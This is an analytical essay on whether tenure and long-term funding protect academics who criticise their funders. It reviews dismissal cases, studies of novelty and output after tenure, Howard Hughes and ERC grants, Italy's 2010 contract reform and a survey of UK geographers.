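Surveys of current staff miss the people who have already lost their jobs. FIRE also keeps a database, Scholars Under Fire, of campus controversies in which somebody tried to have a scholar investigated, penalized or otherwise sanctioned for speech that the US Constitution protects. By 2024 it held more than 1,300 incidents. Comparing how often the tenured and untenured scholars in the database lost their jobs would not show how well tenure protects scholars.

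The database is certainly incomplete. In Honeycutt's survey, 14 percent of respondents said they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for their teaching, research, talks or other speech. If that share held for the roughly 500,000 full-time faculty in the United States, it would come to 70,000 people. The respondents may be unusual, but even if nobody who ignored the survey had ever had such trouble, that still leaves about 880 people at just 55 universities. Many of them had probably received only a private warning, which no outsider would hear about.

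Like the newspapers, the database probably misses many people without tenure who leave quietly, which makes untenured jobs look safer than they are. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a tenured professor may feel able to publicize an investigation that comes to nothing, while an adjunct may go public only after losing the job. If so, tenured professors seem to survive a large share of their controversies partly because they report the trivial ones.

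If tenure works, scholars who have it may feel safe enough to say riskier things and so get into worse trouble. In the invented example below, 1,000 tenured and 1,000 untenured scholars have each caused a controversy, but most of the untenured scholars made only mild statements.

| | With tenure | Without tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Made a mild statement | 200 | 950 |
| Lost their jobs over it | 4 (2%) | 95 (10%) |
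| Made an explosive statement | 800 | 50 |
| Lost their jobs over it | 120 (15%) | 25 (50%) |
| All dismissals | 124 (12.4%) | 120 (12%) |

Here tenure reduces the risk of dismissal by 80 percent for a mild statement and by 70 percent for an explosive one, but the overall dismissal rate is slightly higher for people with tenure. A useful comparison would have to match cases by what the scholar said, who objected and how powerful the objectors were.

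The EDU Ledger's *Budget As Censor* (2026) reports that new data show discipline and layoffs falling hardest on contingent instructors, who are outside the tenure system. This is what one would expect if tenure protects people, but universities short of money also cut contingent posts first, whatever the instructors have said.

### How a tenured professor got her job back

Individual disputes can show what protection the procedures provide once a university has decided to act against an academic. The recent disputes described here concern political speech or quarrels with university leaders, not criticism of a research funder, so they are better evidence about hearings than about how funders behave.

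San José State University accused Sang Hea Kil, a tenured full professor of justice studies, of unprofessional conduct in three pro-Palestinian protests between February and May 2024. In the most serious incident, protesters disrupted a classroom lecture by a visiting professor. Reichman (2026) describes the case in *A Big Win for Academic Freedom*. He testified for Kil as an expert witness, but he quotes the arbitrator's ruling at length, including the parts that went against her.

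A faculty committee heard the case first and found that Kil had broken the university's rules on the time, place and manner of protests in two of the incidents. But it thought the university had made a "meager case" for dismissal, and it recommended no penalty because she had already suffered enough. In November 2025 the university's president, Cynthia Teniente-Matson, rejected that recommendation and dismissed her. Up to this point, Kil's hearing had protected her no better than the Tufts scientists' hearing had protected their salaries, because in both cases a president could overrule the faculty.

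The faculty union's contract with the California State University system, which includes San José State, still allowed Kil to take her case to an outside arbitrator whose decision would bind the university. The arbitrator, Howard Pearlman, held five days of hearings in March 2026 and ruled on June 19. He agreed that Kil had behaved unprofessionally and deserved some discipline, but found dismissal excessive. She had worked at the university for more than 17 years with no earlier discipline. Elsewhere in the system, a professor arrested during the takeover of a building had received only a reprimand, and another who pushed barricades into police officers had received a one-month suspension. Pearlman concluded that Kil's penalty should be no heavier than that suspension and ordered the university to reinstate her with any back pay due.

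The ruling came about 28 months after the disrupted lecture and nearly seven months after the dismissal.

The arbitrator weighed the penalty against the offense, which is the most useful part of the process for a critic of a funder. Kil won even though she had broken a rule. If a university used a late disclosure form or a rude email as a pretext for punishing a critic, a hearing that decided only whether the critic had broken a rule would be little help. However, tenure alone does not guarantee an outside arbitrator. Pearlman also gave weight to Kil's constitutional right to free speech as a public employee, an argument with much less force at a private university or a company.

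Academics without tenure are sometimes reinstated or compensated too. Honeycutt describes Johnson Varkey, a biology instructor whose contract St. Philip's College in Texas reportedly ended after he taught that chromosomes determine sex. The college reinstated him a year later, after FIRE intervened. In June 2023 Texas A&M offered Kathleen McElroy, a former New York Times editor, a job running its journalism program. She withdrew after administrators, alumni and members of the governing board objected to her work on race and diversity, and in August the university paid her $1 million to settle. She got more money, and sooner, than many tenured professors could hope to win in court, but like David Healy in Toronto, she did not get the job.

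### A suspension without a hearing

The University of Texas Rio Grande Valley has kept another tenured professor, Clyde Barrow, away from work without dismissing him. It put him on paid suspension on May 15, 2025, and he cannot use his campus office. According to FIRE's *Texas university keeps professor on suspension for over a year with no end in sight* (2026), the university suspended him for criticizing its leaders. An investigator produced a report in 2025, but by mid-September 2026, after 16 months, Barrow had not had a hearing and did not know whether he would teach again. His lawyer had asked the chancellor of the University of Texas system in late August to step in, but had received no reply. FIRE arranged and pays for that lawyer, so its account is one side of the dispute.

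Barrow has the benefit of still being paid, which Kil did not have while she waited. But he is in some ways worse off than she was, because she could appeal her dismissal, while the university has made no final decision that he could appeal. A rule requiring a hearing before dismissal does not help much if a university can suspend someone indefinitely, so the contract would also need to limit how long a suspension can last and require a hearing soon after it begins.

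Such a suspension would hurt a laboratory scientist most. After 16 months away, she would probably have lost her experiments and staff, and would have little to show a new funder when her current grants ran out.

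## Whether researchers take more risks after tenure

Publication databases now cover enough papers for researchers to compare what thousands of academics worked on before and after tenure, without relying on what academics say about themselves, as surveys do. If Manso is right that people explore more when an employer tolerates failure, professors should take on riskier projects once their jobs are safe. They might also become more willing to annoy a funder, but that needs separate evidence.

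In the largest comparison, Tripodi and colleagues followed 12,611 American faculty in 15 disciplines who received tenure between 2012 and 2015. They examined each person's papers from five years before tenure to five years after. Because the staff records gave only job titles, they treated promotion from assistant to associate professor as the start of tenure, which is usually but not always correct. They left out the humanities, where scholars often write books instead of articles. The main sample included only people who got tenure, so the results describe researchers who had already satisfied their universities.

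### Output, topics and highly cited papers

The average professor published more each year on the tenure track, and output peaked in the year before tenure. It then stayed near the peak in ten mostly laboratory-based disciplines, such as biology and chemistry, and fell in the other five (business, economics, mathematics, political science and sociology). Giorgio Tripodi suggested in Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work* that teams and steady funding may keep laboratory scientists productive. If so, the professors who best maintain their output after tenure are also the ones who still need a funder.

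Professors' output stopped climbing at about the time of tenure, whether they received it six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so age alone can't explain the change. Their publication rates also became more alike as tenure approached and spread out again afterward, as one would expect if a deadline had pushed everyone toward the same standard.

The researchers checked whether professors changed topics by linking any two of a professor's papers that cited the same earlier work, then using an algorithm to sort the linked papers into topics. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about one-third dropped an old one. Almost nobody dropped all their old topics. The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret without a benchmark, because in any career split in the middle, some topics would begin only in the second half.

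Hit papers, those in the top 5 percent by citations for their subfield and year, made up a smaller share of professors' papers after tenure, and their number generally fell too. Professors also tended to publish their most cited paper before tenure. In comparison groups of other scientists, the most cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in a scientist's sequence of papers.

Some fall in hits would occur even if nobody changed how they worked, because universities give tenure to people who have recently done well, and a few of those people were partly lucky. Their luck is unlikely to continue at the same level. A more informative result is that, among the roughly 5,000 professors who started a new topic after tenure, papers on the new topic were more novel and became hits more often than papers that continued an old one.

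### How the novelty score works

The main measure of novelty comes from Uzzi, Mukerjee and colleagues (2013) and depends only on which journals a paper cites. For example, a paper might cite three journals, one on heart disease, one on general medicine and one on insurance.

1. List every pair of cited journals. Three journals make three pairs.
2. For each pair, count how many papers in the whole literature cite both journals. Then find the average count in simulations that shuffle the citations at random.
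3. Subtract the simulated average from the real count and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the simulations vary. The result, a z-score, is negative if the pair is rarer than chance.
4. Rank the paper's z-scores from lowest to highest and take the one a tenth of the way up. The paper counts as novel if that score is below zero.

With invented figures, the three pairs might look like this.

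| Pair of journals | Papers citing both | Average in simulations | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and general medicine | 900 | 600 | 30 | +10 |
| General medicine and insurance | 50 | 60 | 5 | −2 |
| Heart disease and insurance | 10 | 40 | 6 | −5 |

With only three pairs, the score a tenth of the way up is the lowest, −5, so the paper is novel. A paper with a longer reference list needs more rare pairs. If it cites 30 different journals, it has 435 pairs, and about 44 of them must be rarer than chance. If 29 of those journals belong to one field and never form rare pairs with each other, the one outside journal adds only 29 rare pairs, which is too few. With 28 journals from the field and two from outside, there would be 57, which is enough.

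Tripodi and colleagues found that the share of novel papers tended to rise over the eleven years, and that professors' most novel paper came after tenure more often than expected by chance. They got the same result with a different score that ranked each paper only against others from the same subfield and year, so the rise doesn't just reflect science as a whole combining more distant work.

The change is modest. After tenure, a professor's papers were about 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel than the same professor's earlier papers, adjusting for differences between subfields. These professors published about three papers a year, so this amounts to roughly one extra novel paper every twenty years. When the researchers adjusted for journal instead of subfield, the difference shrank to 0.7 points, which suggests that much of the rise came from publishing in different journals.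 Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, overstates the finding when it reports that professors "almost always" published their most novel paper after tenure.

The score may also measure something other than new ideas. Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, tested it on 230,854 physics papers and found that it largely overlapped with measures of how interdisciplinary a paper was. It also missed some papers that led to Nobel Prizes. A paper reporting a great discovery will score low if it cites only the usual physics journals, while adding a routine statistical method from another field may raise a paper's score. Shibayama (2026) says such indicators have had limited testing, with expert ratings available mainly in biomedicine.

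### What the comparison groups show

Tripodi and colleagues compared professors who got tenure with four other groups:

- people with similar American doctorates from the same year who did not have tenure by the end of the period
- people with similar doctorates who moved to Britain, France or Germany
- people with similar doctorates who worked for American government organizations, such as national laboratories
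- staff at two large American universities whose jobs could not lead to tenure

None of these groups showed the same sharp change in output. The comparisons are useful, but people who enter and get through the tenure track differ from those who don't, even when their doctorates match. The first group is the least convincing comparison, since some of its members may have missed tenure because they published less.

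All four comparisons concern the number of papers. The researchers also used random samples of scientists and the government group to check the timing of the most cited paper, but they did not compare the novelty of the groups' work. We therefore don't know whether scientists in national laboratories show the same gradual rise in novelty, which matters a good deal in judging whether tenure causes the rise.

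Tripodi and colleagues describe their findings on novelty as correlational and report no obvious sharp break at tenure like the one in output. A steady rise through the tenure year is equally consistent with tenure having no effect and with tenure encouraging exploration slowly, since a new project may take years to be published.

### Economists after tenure

An earlier study of economists, *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, reached a less flattering conclusion. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018) identified 2,763 people who had worked in the top 50 American economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Their main results cover the 980 they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after. They counted papers in 51 leading journals and split the credit for each paper among its authors.

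They called a paper a "homerun" if it was in the top 10 percent by citations for its year, and a "bomb" if it was in the bottom 10 percent. They also checked the top 5 percent, the cutoff Tripodi and colleagues later used for hits. The last column below combines the two falls.

| Papers per year | Change in the first two years after tenure | Change over the next eight years | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
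| All papers | −30% | −15% | about −40% |
| Top 10 percent | −30% | −35% | about −55% |
| Top 5 percent | −29% | −32% | about −52% |

The share of papers that were homeruns fell from 20 percent in the tenure year to 15 percent ten years later, and the number of bombs rose by 35 percent between the second year after tenure and the tenth. Brogaard and colleagues put little weight on the first two years because professors tend to get tenure just after a success. They thought the decline over the next eight years showed that tenured economists took fewer risks and did weaker work.

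The researchers tested several other explanations. The extra administrative work that tenured professors do would presumably make bombs rarer, because people short of time would drop their least promising projects first. Important papers may take years to attract notice, so the researchers repeated the analysis with papers that had at least ten years to collect citations, and found the same fall. They also found it among economists who began their careers at ten elite universities.

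Brogaard and colleagues also found that economists were no more likely after tenure to work with new coauthors or publish in new journals or subject areas. This does not necessarily contradict the new topics that Tripodi and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A labor economist who moved from studying minimum wages to studying retirement could have a new topic in Tripodi's study without entering a new subject area in Brogaard's.

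### Why citations cannot separate risk from lower effort

Fewer hits could also indicate greater risk-taking. Brogaard and colleagues themselves observe that a failed attempt at innovation "looks a lot like shirking", and this is equally true in citation data. If tenured economists chose harder problems and solved fewer of them, they would publish fewer hits and probably more papers that nobody cited.

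Suppose a professor writes only careful papers on safe topics before tenure, and half of the professor's papers after tenure are of some other kind. The invented figures below show how many of every 100 papers are hits, ordinary papers and bombs.

| Other kind of paper | Results for that kind alone | Professor's results after tenure |
|---|---|---|
| None, all papers stay careful and safe | 20 hits, 70 ordinary, 10 bombs | 20 hits, 70 ordinary, 10 bombs |
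| Careful and risky, with rare successes | 10 hits, 60 ordinary, 30 bombs | 15 hits, 65 ordinary, 20 bombs |
| Careless and safe | 10 hits, 60 ordinary, 30 bombs | 15 hits, 65 ordinary, 20 bombs |
| Careful and risky, with frequent successes | 30 hits, 40 ordinary, 30 bombs | 25 hits, 55 ordinary, 20 bombs |

A professor who turned to risky problems and rarely solved them would have the same citation record as one who became careless. Citations can rule out greater risk-taking only if one assumes that risky work succeeds often enough to produce more highly cited papers as well as more little-cited ones.

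There is some support for that assumption. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, associate novel research with a high potential for major impact but also with more uncertainty about its impact. Fontana and colleagues summarize these results as showing that novel papers are more likely than others to become highly cited, but take longer to do so. Uzzi and colleagues give a reason to doubt the assumption. Among the 17.9 million papers they studied, those with the most impact mostly combined conventional sources and added a few unusual ones. A researcher who relies more heavily on unusual sources may well get fewer citations.

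Paper counts have the same problem, because some failed projects never reach a journal. If every safe project yields a paper but only six in ten risky ones do, a professor who switches five of ten projects from safe to risky will publish, on average, eight papers instead of ten while working just as hard.

Telling risk from low effort would require information from outside the citation record, such as the hours people worked, the grant proposals they wrote and the projects they gave up. Without such data, the economists' record is slightly better evidence of declining effort or quality than of growing boldness, mainly because the researchers found so little branching out, but it doesn't settle the matter.

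The novelty score avoids this problem because it is based on the references a researcher chose, not on how the paper was received. One would expect riskier work to be more novel and produce fewer hits, but the rise in novelty and the fall in hits could have separate causes. Older researchers also seem to write more novel papers whether or not they have just received tenure.

### Aging as a rival explanation

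In May 2026 the journal *Science* published an analysis of 12.5 million scholars by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes the work for the University of Chicago, where Evans teaches. The team measured age from a scholar's first publication and found that older scholars linked previously unconnected work more often. Wu offered a reason in Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site: "as you age, you know more things".

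Tripodi and colleagues found that novelty was 1.6 percentage points higher in the five years after tenure than in the five years before, but professors were also about six years older on average in the later period. If novelty rose by a little under 0.3 points a year for everyone, that alone would produce the difference. The graph would then show no break at tenure, and it shows no obvious one.

Conversely, because older scholars are more likely to have secure jobs, some of what looks like an effect of aging could be an effect of security. One way to separate the two would be to compare how novel the work is among people at the same distance from their doctorate, some with tenure and some still waiting for it. Tripodi and colleagues' result on output is more persuasive than their result on novelty because they separated people by their time to tenure when they studied output.

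The study in *Science* also reported a more contested result, that "disruption" falls with age. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the earlier work it drew on, as if it had replaced that work. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three relevant later papers can get a positive score if two cite it without its references and one cites it with them. When they reproduced the comparison between countries, Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive, with more than half of their papers scoring above zero. The most plausible explanation is that citation habits differ between countries.

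One part of the aging study concerns job security. In 1994, American universities lost the power to make professors retire at 70, which in effect lengthened tenure. Cui and colleagues concluded that this led American scientists to cite older literature than British scientists did. Larrègue and Gingras object that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years, and that another database shows almost no gap between the two countries from 1995 to 2024. They deliberately limited their critique to disruption, so it does not address the rise in novelty with age.

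### An unusual paper need not be an unwelcome one

Even if tenure caused the whole rise in novelty, that would not show that it makes researchers more likely to criticize their funders. The novelty score depends on which journals a paper cites, not on what it concludes. If two teams tested the same company's heart drug and cited the same 30 journals, their papers would get the same score even if one found that the drug works and the other found that it kills people.

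Unwelcome research is often quite conventional. Betty Dong's comparison of thyroid drugs was a very ordinary drug study, and Nancy Olivieri's first warning came out of a clinical trial. Both researchers were at risk because of how the company might react to their results, not because their work needed an unusual combination of sources or was likely to fail.

A funder may welcome novel work. A chemical company could pay a tenured biologist to try a new method for making a product, and the biologist's novelty score would rise while no one examined the company's toxicity data. Someone who starts a new topic after tenure may also need a new grant, which would give them another reason to stay on good terms with funders.

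There is weak evidence that more novel papers are less confrontational. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) reports that among about 41 million papers, the more novel ones tended to be less disruptive. In 2,461 papers that existed in more than one version, disruption fell as revision made the references more unusual. The paper interprets this to mean that novel papers usually extend established ideas to new subjects instead of replacing them. This evidence deserves little weight because it relies on the index that Larrègue and Gingras reject, but it is a further reason not to treat a high novelty score as a sign of dissent.

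### How to measure criticism of funders

A direct test would count how often professors criticized their funders before and after tenure. The researchers running it would first need a list of each professor's funders for each year, including past funders and those the professor had applied to. They could compile it from grant databases, papers' acknowledgments and conflict-of-interest statements. They should finalize the list before reading the professor's work, so that nobody can add a company because a paper criticized it.

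They would then have to find the criticism. Software could make a first selection. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, by Cui, Wu and Evans, used it to classify 236 million citations and labeled those that contrasted or compared one work with another as critical. That label is too broad here, because it would include a polite comparison of two methods. Readers who did not know the author's job status would need to judge whether each selected passage damaged a funder's interests. The study should also include letters to journals, public testimony and newspaper articles, which appear much sooner than research papers and so would show more clearly whether anything changed at tenure.

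Age would also distort a simple comparison of professors before and after tenure. Cui and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one critical citation rose by about 15 percent over thirty years of a career, and the comparison would count some of that rise as an effect of job security. The study would therefore need people at the same career stage who were still waiting for tenure, people on fixed-term contracts, and people who had failed to get tenure.

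Counting criticism of companies that had never funded the professor would also help, because if tenure only made people more argumentative in general, they would criticize these companies more as well. The invented figures below show critical papers per 1,000 papers over two five-year periods. Half of the professors receive tenure between the periods, and the other half, at the same career stage, do not.

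| Who criticizes whom | First period | Second period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly tenured professors, their own funders | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Professors without tenure, their own funders | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Newly tenured professors, other companies | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Professors without tenure, other companies | 20 | 23 | +3 |

Criticism of their own funders rises by 4 more among the newly tenured than among those still without tenure. Criticism of other companies rises by only 1 more. The difference,

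(6 − 2) − (4 − 3) = 3,

is the number of extra critical papers per 1,000 that tenure seems to have released by removing a fear of funders in particular. A study that looked only at newly tenured professors and their own funders would have reported 6.

The sample would have to be large because such papers are probably rare. At 4 per 1,000, the roughly 407,000 papers that Tripodi and colleagues analyzed would contain about 1,600, which might be enough for a comparison across all fields but not within most of them. The researchers would also have to check for people who wrote a critical paper before tenure and held it back until they had it. Their papers would produce a burst just after tenure, followed by a decline. This would be good evidence that fear had delayed the papers, but not that tenure had led anyone to start a new investigation.

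Published papers also leave out the findings that researchers suppressed. Clinical trials partly solve this problem, because researchers often have to register a trial before they know its result. One could check whether tenured investigators publish a larger share of their registered trials than untenured ones with the same kind of sponsor, and whether the difference is greatest when the drug fails. Researchers in most other fields don't register studies in advance, so one would have to ask them in confidence what they had left unpublished.

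## Whether longer funding and contracts short of tenure have the same effect

Tenure commits an employer for decades, and few institutions outside universities will promise that much. A five-year grant or contract is a much smaller commitment, so it matters how much of tenure's benefit it can provide. Economists have studied several such commitments, often by comparing people who received one with similar people who did not, which is hard to do with tenure. But like the researchers who studied tenure, they mostly measured citations, novelty and output, not criticism of funders.

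### Howard Hughes investigators

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and strongly advised him to drop the third, a method for targeting particular genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third anyway, knowing he would lose the funding if he had no good results by the time the grant came up for renewal. The work later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), but they suspect that Capecchi was unusual. They wanted to know whether more lenient funding terms would lead more scientists to take such risks.

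The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, offers such terms to selected scientists, who stay at their own universities.

| | Standard NIH project grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually three to five years | Usually five years, and typically renewed at least once |
| What the money is for | A defined project | A person, who can change projects |
| First renewal | As strict as any other | Lenient |
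| After a refusal | The money stops | Two more years of funding while the scientist looks for other support |

The institute picks people who are already very successful, so a comparison with ordinary scientists would be useless. Azoulay and colleagues took 73 investigators whom it appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on ordinary grants. From each person's highly cited papers, NIH funding, gender, degree, career age and type of laboratory, they estimated the chance, p, that the institute would have appointed that person. They then gave each prize winner a weight of

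p ÷ (1 − p).

The comparison gives more weight to prize winners who more closely resemble the investigators. A winner with an estimated 50 percent chance of appointment counts as one person, and one with a 20 percent chance counts as a quarter of a person. The economists dropped 49 people who had no good match and measured how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

On this measure, the appointment raised the number of papers by 39 percent, papers in the top 5 percent by citations by 55 percent, and papers in the top 1 percent by 97 percent. Investigators also had about 35 percent more "flops", papers with a lower citation rank than anything they had published before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as a sign of riskier work, because failures would not be expected to increase if the foundation had merely picked rising stars. But people who publish more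 will usually have more flops. When the economists used the same kind of comparison for both, the total number of papers was about 26 percent higher and the number of flops 31 to 37 percent higher, so the share of papers that flopped was only slightly higher.

The evidence that the investigators changed subjects is more convincing. Medical librarians attach standard keywords to papers, and 8.5 percent of the keywords on the investigators' later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4 percent for the prize winners. The gap remained after weighting. The investigators' keywords were also newer, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

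For about three years the two groups published highly cited papers at much the same rate, and the investigators began to publish more of them only after four or five years. Many grants, including a good number in AI safety, would have ended by then.

### What else the investigators had

The investigators had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists on NIH grants. They also received detailed advice from eminent reviewers and seem to have attracted better students. Prestige probably explains little, because a separate study found that appointment had only a modest effect on citations to papers the investigators had already written. The selection committee may have been good at choosing people who were about to move into new areas of research. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the whole package had an effect, but much weaker evidence that the length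 of the commitment did so on its own.

Eligible scientists also had to have tenure or be on the tenure track. The investigators and the prize winners mostly held similar university posts, so the study compares long and short funding among people with similar jobs. That comparison is relevant to a tenured critic, who can still lose her grants, but it can't show whether a five-year contract would embolden someone without a permanent post.

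The appointments were less secure than they sound. The institute ended 15.5 percent of them after the first term, and about 28 percent of the remainder after the second, so the chance of surviving both reviews was

0.845 × 0.717 ≈ 61%.

Output had no detectable influence on the first decision but a clear one on the second.

The value of such an appointment to a critic depends on when she publishes, whereas a tenured professor has no renewal date to plan around. Suppose an investigation takes three years. If the critic starts it at the beginning of a five-year term, she publishes with two years of the term left, plus two years of phase-down. If she starts in the third year, she publishes just as the reviewers are deciding whether to renew her, with only the phase-down left. A three-year grant would have run out by the time she published.

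The institute's money also protects an investigator better from other funders than from the institute itself, which decides on renewal. She may find it hard to return to ordinary grants. When the institute's investigators applied to the NIH, reviewers gave them an average score of 178, compared with 162 for the prize winners, on a scale where lower is better. The investigators may have proposed stranger work, or put less effort into their applications because they had other money.

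### European Research Council grants

The European Union set up the European Research Council in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. Its grants last up to five years and average about €2 million. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied about 10,000 applications from the council's first seven years. Unlike in the Howard Hughes study, they could compare winners with applicants who had reached the final round and lost.

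They used novelty as a proxy for risk, but scored it more strictly than Uzzi and colleagues had. A paper scored highly if it cited pairs of journals that nobody had cited together before, especially journals from distant fields. An applicant counted as a risk-taker if at least one of their papers in a five-year period scored in the top 1 percent for its field and year.

Senior winners took no more risks after the grant than senior applicants who lost. Early-career winners, who had finished their doctorates 2 to 12 years earlier, did take more risks than the finalists who lost. The changes within each group, shown below, make this difference weaker evidence for long funding than it first appears. They are given on the scale of the statistical model, where a higher number means a greater chance of publishing a highly novel paper.

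| Early-career finalists | Change after the decision |
|---|---|
| Winners | +0.11 |
| Losers | −0.17 |
| Difference | 0.28 |

Roughly 60 percent of the difference arose because the losers became more cautious. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest a problem with using the losers to infer what the winners would have done without a grant, since losing may itself have changed how the losers behaved. Veugelers and colleagues tentatively suggest that the losers had learned that risk-taking is not rewarded and were preparing to apply again. About 37 percent of those who fail to win a starting grant do reapply. Having less money for ambitious projects could also explain the decline in risk-taking.

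If the first explanation is right, these researchers received a rejection, guessed what the next panel would want and adjusted their work. Nobody had reprimanded them or told them to avoid unusual work. Researchers who believe that a funder dislikes criticism could easily adjust in the same way.

The unsuccessful applicants had some reason for their guess, since applicants with a highly novel paper in their record were less likely to win than others with similar citations. The difference was larger for early-career applicants. The council had told its panels to favor bold work but let them choose the winners. Long grants, like tenure, may therefore go mainly to researchers who have already avoided risky work.

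The gain for early-career winners disappears if the cutoff for a novel paper is the top 5 percent instead of the top 1 percent, or if one uses a version of Uzzi's score. It appears in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences. Veugelers and colleagues followed people for only five years after they applied, which may be too short given how slowly the Howard Hughes investigators pulled ahead. *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, the version published in a journal in 2025, replaced "risky" in the title with "novel", which more accurately describes what the study measured.

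Veugelers and colleagues had expected a smaller effect on senior researchers, because they already have secure posts and other funding. This is consistent with the Howard Hughes results, since the typical investigator was close to the tenure decision when the institute appointed them. Long funding may have the largest effect on researchers who are good enough to win it but not yet established.

Steady funding from their own institution may also suit junior researchers better than competitive grants do. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, summarize a Japanese study that compared competitive grants with internal block funding. Competitive grants were associated with more novel work on average, but this held only for high-status scientists, and among low-status scientists they were associated with less novel work.

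### Italy's reform of 2010

Italy, by contrast, made new assistant professors' jobs less secure. Until 2010 its universities hired them on permanent contracts, with a three-year probation that nearly everyone passed. A law approved that December replaced these posts with two kinds of fixed-term contract. The first lasts up to three years and does not lead to any particular job. The second lasts three years and becomes a permanent associate professorship if the holder earns a national qualification, which depends heavily on publications. About 90 percent of new assistant professors had one of the new contracts by 2013, and all of them did by 2016.

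Nieddu, Nisticò and Pandolfi (2025), in *The Effects of Tenure-Track Systems on Selection and Productivity in Economics*, studied who still wanted an academic job after the reform. The reform applied to every subject, but it mattered more in economics, where about half of new PhDs went into academia, than in fields such as medicine or veterinary science, where fewer than 30 percent did. They therefore compared how careers changed in economics with how they changed in the less academic fields.

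Before the reform, 32 percent of economists held a professorship of some rank in Italy five years after their doctorates. The reform cut that share by nearly 17 percentage points. The chance of an academic job abroad doubled, rising by about 4 points, and more economists went into government and business. The fall in Italian professorships lasted at least nine years, so the reform had not simply delayed appointments.

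The strongest candidates seem to have been the most likely to leave. Economists who had held a university scholarship during the doctorate were more likely to go abroad after the reform, though the difference is only marginally significant. A second comparison, based on who had published a paper by the end of the doctorate, points the same way. Family background also mattered. The share working in Italian academia, including postdocs, fell by about 23 percentage points among economists whose fathers were out of work when they started university, and by about 11 points among the rest. Researchers with a family to fall back on can more easily accept an insecure job and, presumably, quarrel with a funder.

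The main reason to doubt the estimates is that the government was also cutting university budgets and restricting hiring in these years. Nieddu and colleagues reply that a shortage of posts should have left universities with the best candidates, and that economists who went abroad did not put more weight on the lack of suitable jobs in Italy than before. They admit they can't rule out this explanation. The law also changed promotion and pay, so the estimates cover the whole reform.

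Still, the result makes sense, because security was the main compensation for low pay. Italian academics earned €800 to €1,200 a month less than those in France, Germany or Britain, and their pay did not rise when they lost that security. An institution that offers a critic a three-year post instead of a permanent one should expect to pay more or attract weaker candidates.

### Why more output is not more candor

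Nieddu and colleagues also compared economists hired between 2010 and 2012, when both kinds of contract were available. The two groups published about the same number of papers. But eleven years after their doctorates, those who had started on the new contracts had over a third more articles in highly ranked journals.

This is weaker evidence than the result on entry, because the contracts were not randomly assigned and the groups may have differed in ability or ambition. The gap was also still widening after eleven years, though many of the fixed-term group had presumably won permanent posts by then. If fear of losing the job were the only cause, the gap would probably have levelled off.

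Even if insecurity did raise output, it could still discourage researchers from criticizing their funders. Suppose an economist on a three-year contract has to choose between two studies. One examines whether a bank that supports her department misled its customers, and may take years or yield nothing publishable. The other refines a popular model and has a good chance of being published in a leading journal. If she needs publications to qualify for a permanent post, she will probably choose the second, and her record will improve. A department full of people who made that choice would look more productive than before, but could have no one willing to criticize its funders.

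Job security does not always go with lower output. In *Who benefits from job security*, Ambrasat and Fabian (2023) surveyed 4,134 postdocs at German universities and found that those with secure contracts were more satisfied and more productive, after accounting for other features of their work. Universities may give secure contracts to their most productive postdocs, so this does not prove that security raised output, but it makes it harder to argue that secure researchers stop working.

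### What geographers on fixed-term contracts report

People's accounts of their choices are better evidence of fear of a topic than publication counts are. Squire, Esson and colleagues (2025), in *States of Precarity in UK HE Geography*, surveyed 364 people who worked or had worked in British geography departments, 133 of them on fixed-term contracts. About 53 percent of the fixed-term staff said they could not plan for the future, and another 38 percent said their contracts limited their ability to plan. One had avoided long-term projects because they did not know whether they would still be there the next year.

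One geographer, who now has a permanent job, recalled that years of insecure work "made me feel pressured to focus on 'topical', 'buzz worthy' issues". James Esson, one of the researchers, said in Times Higher Education's *Use of fixed-term posts 'stifling more critical research'* (2026) that people may choose "safer, but more palatable" research to get a job, with serious consequences for critical work.

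That is plausible, but the survey supports it only loosely. Its evidence on topics is mainly individual comments, which can't show how many people avoided a critical subject. Also, "critical" work in geography usually means work that challenges power or inequality in general, and most of it doesn't threaten the organization that pays for it. About 28.5 percent of fixed-term staff did not feel confident speaking freely in their departments, but the question was about their experiences of fixed-term contracts, so the figure doesn't measure how many were afraid to criticize a funder.

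The respondents volunteered, mostly after hearing of the survey through social media and mailing lists, and people unhappy with their contracts had more reason to answer. Squire and colleagues estimate that they reached about a tenth of British academic geographers. They collected the answers between July and October 2023, before the worst of the recent university job cuts.

About 45 percent of staff on permanent contracts still felt at least somewhat precarious, which is less surprising in a country where universities can make academics redundant. More than a third had been on probation for over three years. One person on a visa said that the ease of dismissal during probation "always made me question how far I could push", particularly during strikes.

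In a report published by the Royal Geographical Society, 72 percent of permanent staff who had once held fixed-term contracts still felt some effect from them. "It is hard to believe that 'permanent means permanent'," one said. If that is common, studies that look for a change in behavior soon after someone gets a secure post may miss part of it. The finding also suggests that an institution should give a critic security early, before caution becomes a habit.

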